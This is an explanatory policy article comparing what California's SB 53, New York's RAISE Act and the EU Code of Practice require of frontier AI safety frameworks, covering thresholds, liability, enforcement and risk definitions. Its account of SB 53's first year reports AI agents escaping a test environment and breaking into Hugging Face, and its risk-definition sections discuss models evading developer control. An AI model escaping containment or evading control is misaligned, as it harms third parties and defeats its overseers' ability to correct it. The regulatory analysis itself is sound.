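# What California, New York and the European Union require a frontier AI safety framework to contain

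## The three instruments and whom they bind

A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it assesses and limits their gravest risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most frameworks name the abilities that would make a model dangerous, describe how the developer tests for them, and list the mitigations (refusal training, restricted access, tighter security) that the developer will apply if a model has them. Three legal instruments now govern what a framework must contain: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code").

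AI companies began publishing safety frameworks shortly before the law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies each promised to publish one. Nobody could enforce that promise, so a company that wrote a framework with little in it, or quietly dropped an inconvenient commitment, risked only its reputation.

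California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went well beyond frameworks. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency instead. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, follows that advice. Finding (l) of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, says that the major developers have made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore made the existing practice compulsory for the biggest developers.

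### The three texts

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It calls the document a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (§22757.11(g) of the Business and Professions Code). A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

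New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form that, like SB 1047, forbade a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite, S8828, on 27 March 2026. That bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one whose definitions and findings follow SB 53 almost word for word. It dropped the ban on deployment and moved the starting date from the ninetieth day after signature to 1 January 2027. Many summaries of the RAISE Act date from 2025 and describe the repealed text.

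Unlike the other two instruments, the Code is not itself law. The legal duties come from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. Article 55 does not mention a framework. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns the article's general duties into ten commitments, the first of which is to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework".

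Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with Article 55 is mandatory, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the article since 2 August 2026. Signatories use the Code to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes itself as a guide for demonstrating compliance and states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The Commission could in principle find that a company had followed every measure in the Code and still fallen short of the Act.

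The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, dated 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code must still satisfy Article 55. Under Article 55(2), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, though they have no specific duty to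 write a framework with the contents it prescribes.

### Coverage tests

The California and New York laws use the same two-step test. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. Other frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, the laws' term for the most serious kinds of failure.

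The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold long after its first release. Revenue is counted across affiliates, so a laboratory with no sales of its own counts as large if its parent has enough revenue. Investment does not count as revenue, so an independent laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has not yet sold a product can train a model far above 10^26 operations without being required to have a framework in either state.

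Responsibility is harder to assign for modified models. Suppose one company openly releases a model that took 9×10^25 operations to train, and a second company uses another 2×10^25 to improve it. The total is 1.1×10^26, which makes the result a frontier model under the wording of §22757.11(i). But the definition of a frontier developer, in subdivision (h), depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used enough by itself. On that reading, no frontier developer is responsible for the model. Subdivision (h) also refers back to the counting method in (i), which includes the original training run, so a court could decide that the second company is responsible after all. New York copied both definitions, so its law has the same difficulty. In the EU, under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes a provider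 in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

New York's law has two limits that California's lacks. Under §1425, it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, a condition that any widely sold model will meet. §1426 exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research, and it also exempts the public research consortium Empire AI.

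The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and it has no revenue test. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its benchmark performance and number of business users.

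A company with $2 billion in annual revenue might train a model with 3×10^25 operations and sell it in San Francisco, New York and Paris. The model is below the two states' threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of more than three, so it is not a frontier model there. The company's revenue doesn't change this, because the revenue test only separates large frontier developers from small ones. Neither state requires a framework, a release report or incident reports for this model. If the company also had a second model above 10^26 operations, it would need a framework, but that framework would only have to cover its "frontier models" and could leave out the smaller one.

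The same model is at three times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If the company learns on 1 March that its training run will pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 March, under Article 52(1). If it has signed the Code and notifies the Commission on 15 March, it must confirm its Framework under Measure 1.1 by 12 April, or two weeks before the model goes on the market if that comes sooner. It must then give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, access to an unredacted copy within five business days of the confirmation.

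Conversely, a start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations does not need a framework in California or New York, but has all the duties of Article 55 in the EU. The only relief it might get there is the simplified procedures that the Code allows for smaller firms.

The number of training operations is a rough proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. The California legislature acknowledged this in finding (n), where it warned that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, but the European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, without a new law.

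### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override both state laws but so far has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, and in April 2026 the department joined a suit against Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is a House bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section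 Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists both laws among the targets, along with Illinois's similar SB 315. On 19 November Trahan proposed a softer version that would let more protective state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that none of the year's main federal moves against state AI laws had been a statute.

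### Framework, model report and incident report

Each regime requires three kinds of document, and commentators often attribute the contents of one to another. The framework sets out the developer's standing rules for all its covered models. The second document reports on a single model when it is released, and the third reports on a single incident after it occurs.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | The Code |
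|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Frontier AI framework, §22757.12(a); public | Frontier AI framework, §1421(1); public | Safety and Security Framework, Commitment 1; goes to the AI Office |
| One model | Transparency report, §22757.12(c); public | Transparency report, §1421(3); public | Model Report, Commitment 7; goes to the AI Office |
| One event | Critical safety incident report, §22757.13(c); confidential | Critical safety incident report, §1422(3); confidential | Serious incident report, Commitment 9; goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

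A framework might state, for instance, that the developer tests every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and explain what the developer does if the result is bad. The transparency report for a particular model then summarises the developer's tests of that model and their results. If that model later escapes the developer's control and someone dies, the developer files an incident report.

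Under California's §22757.12(c)(3), a developer may include its transparency report in a system card, the technical description usually published with a new model. The law makes no such allowance for the framework, so even a thorough system card does not replace it. In the EU, the most demanding disclosures belong in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3 (Samwald et al.), it must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. None of that has to appear in the Framework, and the public may see only summaries of either document, which signatories publish "as necessary" under Commitment 10.

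New York also requires a disclosure statement, which belongs to none of these types and contains nothing about risk. Under §1428, a large frontier developer must file a statement listing its owners, addresses and contact persons, and renew it at least every two years.

### The required contents

Under §22757.12(a) of SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten things:

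1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
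5. Using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. Securing unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
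9. Instituting internal governance to ensure that the developer carries out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

§1421(1) of the RAISE Act contains the same ten items in the same order, with the letters (a) to (j) in place of numbers.

Measure 1.1 of the Code divides the matter differently. A signatory's Framework must contain:

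- A high-level description of the processes and measures, both existing and planned, for assessing and mitigating systemic risk (second paragraph).
- The trigger points at which the signatory will run additional, lighter evaluations during a model's life, with a justification (point 1).
- The criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, including the "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, with a justification (point 2(a)).
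- A high-level description of the mitigations that each tier would call for (point 2(b)).
- Estimates of when the signatory expects to have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far, with the reasoning behind them (point 2(c)).
- Whether outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process (point 2(d)).
- How the signatory allocates responsibility for systemic risk within its organisation (point 3).
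- How the signatory will update the Framework and confirm the new version (point 4).

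## Duties to describe, to justify and to act

A law can impose three kinds of duty on a developer that tests its models for their usefulness to bioweapon makers. It can require the developer to describe the test and the score that counts as dangerous, to justify that score, or to run the test and hold back a model that fails, whatever the developer's own document says. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require the developer to describe what it will do, and then to do what it has described. The Code requires description, justification and action.

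### "Approaches", "handles" and "justification"

The two state laws list the same ten items but introduce them in different words. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the items (§22757.12(a)). The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them (§1421(1)).

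An approach can be little more than an attitude, so a company could truthfully write that it takes a risk-based approach to capability thresholds without having any threshold that it could state as a number or a test result. That statement would be a poor description of how the company handles thresholds, and it would not be detailed. New York's wording points to the actual procedure, meaning which tests the company runs, at what stage, and who decides on the results. A developer might argue that "handles" means the same as "approaches", but a court would still have to give "in detail" some meaning, because courts try not to read statutes in a way that makes words redundant. The New York act is not yet in force, so no court has had to interpret it.

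The Code requires less detail than New York does. For most measures, Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description". But the Code adds a requirement that signatories justify their systemic risk tiers and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their forecasts of reaching the next tier. For example, a signatory that sets a tier at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in producing a pathogen must explain why the risk below that point is acceptable.

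The state laws require a developer to give reasons only when it materially modifies its framework or redacts part of it. A developer in California must therefore justify moving a threshold, but does not have to explain why it chose the original one.

The Code also requires the Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which roughly means at the forefront of current research and practice, so a Framework that met this requirement in 2025 may not meet it in 2027.

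Much of the Code applies to a signatory regardless of what its Framework contains. Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. The signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add mitigations and repeat the assessment, and it may not go ahead until the risks are acceptable. Between full assessments, it must keep running lighter evaluations and monitor the model in use. Measure 2.1 makes the four specified systemic risks part of every assessment, so a signatory must assess each of its models for cyber offence, for example, even if its Framework never mentions that risk.

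SB 53 and the RAISE Act also impose some duties regardless of what the framework says. Developers must review the framework every year, publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. These are all duties to publish or report, and neither law requires a developer to run a particular test or adopt a particular safeguard. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that frontier models still do not have to meet any substantive standard before release.

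### Liability for breaking one's own framework

Both state laws require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so the developer must do what its framework says it will do. A company might write that it will release no model above a certain biological threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its filters. In California, breaking that promise is a violation under §22757.15(a), which penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general can sue over the breach even though the legislature did not itself require the promise.

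The same provision penalises a developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable ..." (§22757.12(e)(2)). Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a safeguard has still failed to comply with it, though it may escape liability for telling the public that it complied. New York copied both the ban and the exception.

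| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| Private suits | None for the civil penalty (§22757.15(b)) | The act creates no right to sue (§1427(2)) | None under the Act, though downstream providers may complain to the AI Office (Article 89) |

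Ten violations could cost a company with $20 billion in revenue at most $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. The European maximum for the same company is $600 million. Neither state law defines a "violation", so it is unclear whether a developer that skips one safeguard for three months commits one violation or one for each day or each model. The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, but neither act sets a civil penalty for failing to do so.

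The EU can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching its Framework alone. A signatory to the Code commits to implementing its Framework and, at least every twelve months, recording any departures from it and the reasons for them. But the Code is not law, so the Commission would have to show that a departure meant the company failed to meet the requirements of Article 55. A company that broke an unusually strict promise while still managing its risks adequately could therefore be liable under California law but not under EU law.

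Besides fines, the Commission's enforcement powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The penalty clauses for framework breaches in the two state laws provide only for monetary penalties.

A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, is responsible for implementing the state's act. Large frontier developers pay the office's costs in proportional shares (§1428(4)). The office cannot fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because that requires a civil action by the attorney general. Its main power is to adopt rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" (§1429). The section's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending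 frameworks to the office. The office could plausibly issue a rule on how much detail the act requires when it says "in detail". A rule that every developer must use the same biological threshold would be harder to defend, because the extra powers listed in §1429 all concern information.

Nobody in California has a comparable power. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires, can make regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. That leaves the meaning of "approaches" to the attorney general, the courts and the legislature.

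### A framework of ten vague sentences

A hypothetical framework has one sentence for each of the ten items. The third reads "We apply mitigations appropriate to the risks that our assessments identify", and the seventh reads "We maintain robust practices to secure our model weights".

A framework that turns each statutory item into a first-person sentence has its best chance of complying in California, because it covers every item and each sentence describes an approach, if only loosely. The attorney general could reply that "describes how" requires a method, and that these sentences only restate the statute. Section 5(b) of the act would support that argument, since it directs courts to construe the act liberally to effectuate its purposes, as would finding (l), which calls for "standardized, and objective reporting". A sentence that merely repeats its item should therefore fail, but one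 with a little content, such as "We compare each model's results with those of human experts before deciding on mitigations", might well pass.

In Albany the same document fails from 1 January 2027, because ten general sentences do not describe anything in detail.

In the EU, the document would fail under the Code because it has no measurable tiers, no justification for them and no estimate of when the company will reach the next one. Its brevity alone would not make it fail, since the Code accepts high-level descriptions of mitigations and recital (c) lets the level of detail vary with the size of the risk. The signatory would also still have to do everything Measure 1.2 requires. If the company had not signed the Code, the Commission could not fault the document itself, but the document would be poor evidence of compliance with Article 55.

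Vagueness also helps developers in California by making their duty to comply with their own frameworks harder to enforce. It is difficult to prove, for example, that a company broke a promise to apply "appropriate" mitigations.

### The case for self-binding, and its weak point

Supporters of the state laws rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and the science changes too fast for a legislature to fix good rules in advance. Developers should therefore write the rules themselves.
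2. Publication lets researchers, customers, journalists and rivals compare those rules, so a company with a feeble plan suffers for it.
3. Liability prevents a company from publishing an impressive plan and then ignoring it.

If all three hold, a developer has good reason both to write a serious plan and to follow it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the first premise. They argue that policymakers face a dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Brookings similarly argues that disclosure can build the information base that future AI policy will need. On this view, the frameworks would be useful even if they changed no company's behaviour, because legislators could learn from them.

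The objection is that the third premise undermines the second. A developer is liable for what it promises, so every specific commitment adds legal risk that a vague one would mostly avoid. A lawyer reviewing the draft will want to replace "we will" with "we aim to". Concern for its reputation gives the developer a reason to keep the specific wording only if enough readers would notice the change and care about it.

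Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Supporters reply that a developer cannot leave out an awkward subject, because its framework must cover all ten items. Nor can it quietly weaken a commitment, because it must publish any material modification within 30 days and justify it. They add that California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation of the act, including a breach of the framework (§1107.1 of the Labor Code). The RAISE Act has no such protection.

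Another reply is that the penalties are too small to make lawyers cut many promises. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. But a penalty too small to discourage promises would also do little to enforce them, so accepting this reply means rejecting part of the third premise.

The better replies deal with developers that say nothing or quietly weaken their commitments. They do little about developers that set undemanding thresholds from the start, because they have no demanding commitments to weaken. New York's "in detail" requirement reduces this problem, because a developer must describe even a modest plan clearly enough for others to criticise it. The Code goes further by requiring the developer to justify the plan to a regulator.

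### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

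The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

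OpenAI denied any violation. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

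The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 has no rule on how to interpret an unclear framework. If the developer's own reading prevails whenever the text is ambiguous, developers benefit from writing vague frameworks. If a court instead reads the text as an informed outsider would, a developer that has departed from its framework cannot defend itself with an explanation in a system card. It would have to change the framework itself and publish the change with a justification. The good-faith exception would not help OpenAI against the main charge,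 which concerns missing safeguards rather than a false statement. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

Two more accusations followed. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards to be in place before development continues. In September, the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's new Astra models. The group told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*) that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including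 one on loss of control.

The accusations are some evidence for the second premise, that outsiders will read frameworks closely and compare them with what companies do. They also fit the objection, because they relied on levels, safeguards and publication promises that OpenAI had written down and critics could check. Critics would have had little to say about a framework of ten vague sentences.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the wording of an SB 53 violation. But its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. One likely reason is that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and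 SB 53 offers only a civil penalty (§22757.15). SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so he did not need to rely on it.

OpenAI told Boone that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also said that it had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face hack and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

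Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is right, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to verify what happened inside a company.

Private groups have also sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), joined by three other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the law does not settle whether a private plaintiff may use a developer's violation of its framework to prove unfair competition.

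Ziosi and colleagues, writing days before Bonta sued, call SB 53 "a critical first step". They note that risks that were hypothetical when it passed are now documented, and that New York and Illinois have followed its model. They also say that one of California's choices in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be. Specialists therefore still treated the meaning of the law's central duty as open more than a year after Newsom signed it.

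SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services only summaries and incident reports, with no power to inspect a model, demand test data or order an audit. The paper therefore overstates the verification when it calls the law "trust but verify" and says the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the paper's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

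By autumn, both the governor and OpenAI, the largest target of the complaints, wanted a stronger law. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November 2026, presents recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, developers would no longer write their own minimum rules, and California would move from a duty to describe towards a duty to act.

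### Who may read the framework

The state laws require a developer to publish its framework on its website. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years (California §22757.12(f); New York §1421(5)). For example, a company might remove the names of the pathogens it uses in its tests and state in their place that it withheld them to protect public safety.

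Neither law requires the developer to send the unredacted framework to a regulator, though the New York office could use §1429 to require developers to send their frameworks. For now, officials in California read the same redacted text as everyone else unless they use a subpoena. The duty to comply presumably covers the redacted passages too, but outsiders cannot check whether a company has complied with them.

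In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office gets the unredacted Framework and must keep confidential information secret under Article 78 of the AI Act. The public gets a summary, and only if and as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks (Measure 10.2). The signatory may leave out anything that would weaken its mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The difference matters less for the biggest American developers, because California already requires them to publish a framework, which Europeans can read online. They may still keep a separate European document containing material that no state law requires, such as forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier.

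The difference matters most for a company that the state laws do not require to have a framework, such as the start-up from the earlier example, with $80 million in revenue. If it signs the Code, the AI Office will hold its full Framework, but the public may see only a short summary or nothing. If the start-up then broke its own rules, the AI Office could find out, but a group like the Midas Project might have no published framework to compare with its conduct.

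## Which harms a framework must address

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so a developer can leave every other harm out of its framework without breaking either law. It is unclear whether a developer that chooses to cover more would be bound by the extra promises. If it added a chapter on election manipulation, which is outside the definition, and then ignored it, California's attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The developer could reply that, under §22757.11(g), only protocols for catastrophic risks belong to a framework, so the chapter was never part of one.

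### The state definition, element by element

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in §22757.11(c) (AGORA's copy). New York copied the definition into §1420(3) (New York State Senate's text), so the analysis below applies to both states. A risk must meet every element of the definition to count as catastrophic.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the acts define neither word. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that no reasonable developer would anticipate. "Material" must refer mainly to likelihood, because the definition covers severity separately. But a developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack using its model cannot tell from the text whether that risk is material.

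The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The developer's conduct need not be the only cause, so a harm can count even if a human attacker carries out the attack. "Storage" matters because thieves could steal the weights of a model the developer never released.

The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough. The casualty and property thresholds apply separately, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of equipment meets neither.

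"Serious injury" has no definition, which leaves open whether severe psychological harm counts. "Property" includes intangible property (§22757.11(l)), so stolen cryptocurrency or destroyed data can count. §22757.16 excludes "the loss of value of equity", so a fall in a company's share price does not count, and New York has the same rule in §1423. This exclusion could decide a case, because a cyberattack on a listed company may reduce its market value by far more than the cost of repairs. Neither act mentions lost revenue, and a developer would probably argue that revenue a business never received is not lost property.

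All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", another term that the acts leave undefined. The history of California's bill suggests a narrow meaning. In July 2025, the draft read "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed the last five words before passing the bill. In its September analysis, the committee lists narrower definitions and new exemptions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

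New York's original act used a different concept, "critical harm", which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records. The table compares the current definition with the two earlier texts.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act now | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 100 | 100 or more |
| Financial floor | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
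| Harms counted together | One incident | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No limit stated |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only as crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, under the same condition | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, under the same condition |
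| Evading control | Listed | Listed | Not listed separately |

The current definition therefore includes smaller disasters than the earlier texts did, but fewer kinds of disaster. New York's original act also counted harm that a person inflicted with a model's help only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The rewritten act dropped these conditions, though §1427(3) still lets a developer argue that someone else is responsible.

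### Three kinds of conduct

A large enough harm counts only if the incident involves a frontier model doing one of three things.

Clause (A) covers giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It applies even if a human is in charge throughout. The clause does not mention acquisition, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model that helps a group buy and smuggle a finished weapon. It also excludes conventional explosives, so the definition does not apply if a model helps someone build a truck bomb that kills 200 people.

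Clause (B) covers what the model does on its own. The conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In either case, it must happen with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The four crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, and the act does not explain how to find one in a model. Honest mistakes seem clearly outside the clause. A doctor who killed 60 patients by mistakenly stating the wrong dose would not have committed murder, so the same error by a medical chatbot would not count as murder under the clause.

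Clause (C), "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", does not require a crime. It would apply to a model that, after being ordered to stop, kept adjusting a power grid until the grid failed, if the damage was large enough.

### The exclusions

Paragraph (c)(2) excludes three kinds of risk from the definition. The most important exclusion covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

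The scope of the exclusion depends on the word "form". The committee's September analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training questioned several chatbots about pandemics. Within an hour they had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, detailed protocols, and a way to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Even if every fact was already in print, the plan was not available in a substantially similar form if the facts were scattered over forty papers and no public source had combined them into a plan for a beginner.

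The second exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government", such as military use, but not state or foreign government activity. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models other companies build into their products.

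California's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, because §1107(a) of the Labor Code refers to a "foundation model" where the framework provisions refer to a "frontier model". The law can therefore protect a frontier developer's safety employee who reports a danger from one of the developer's smaller models, even though the framework need not mention that model.

### Systemic risk in the EU

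Article 3(65) of the AI Act contains no body count, dollar figure or list of forbidden conduct. It defines systemic risk by three conditions, which Samwald and colleagues set out as "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
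- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it.

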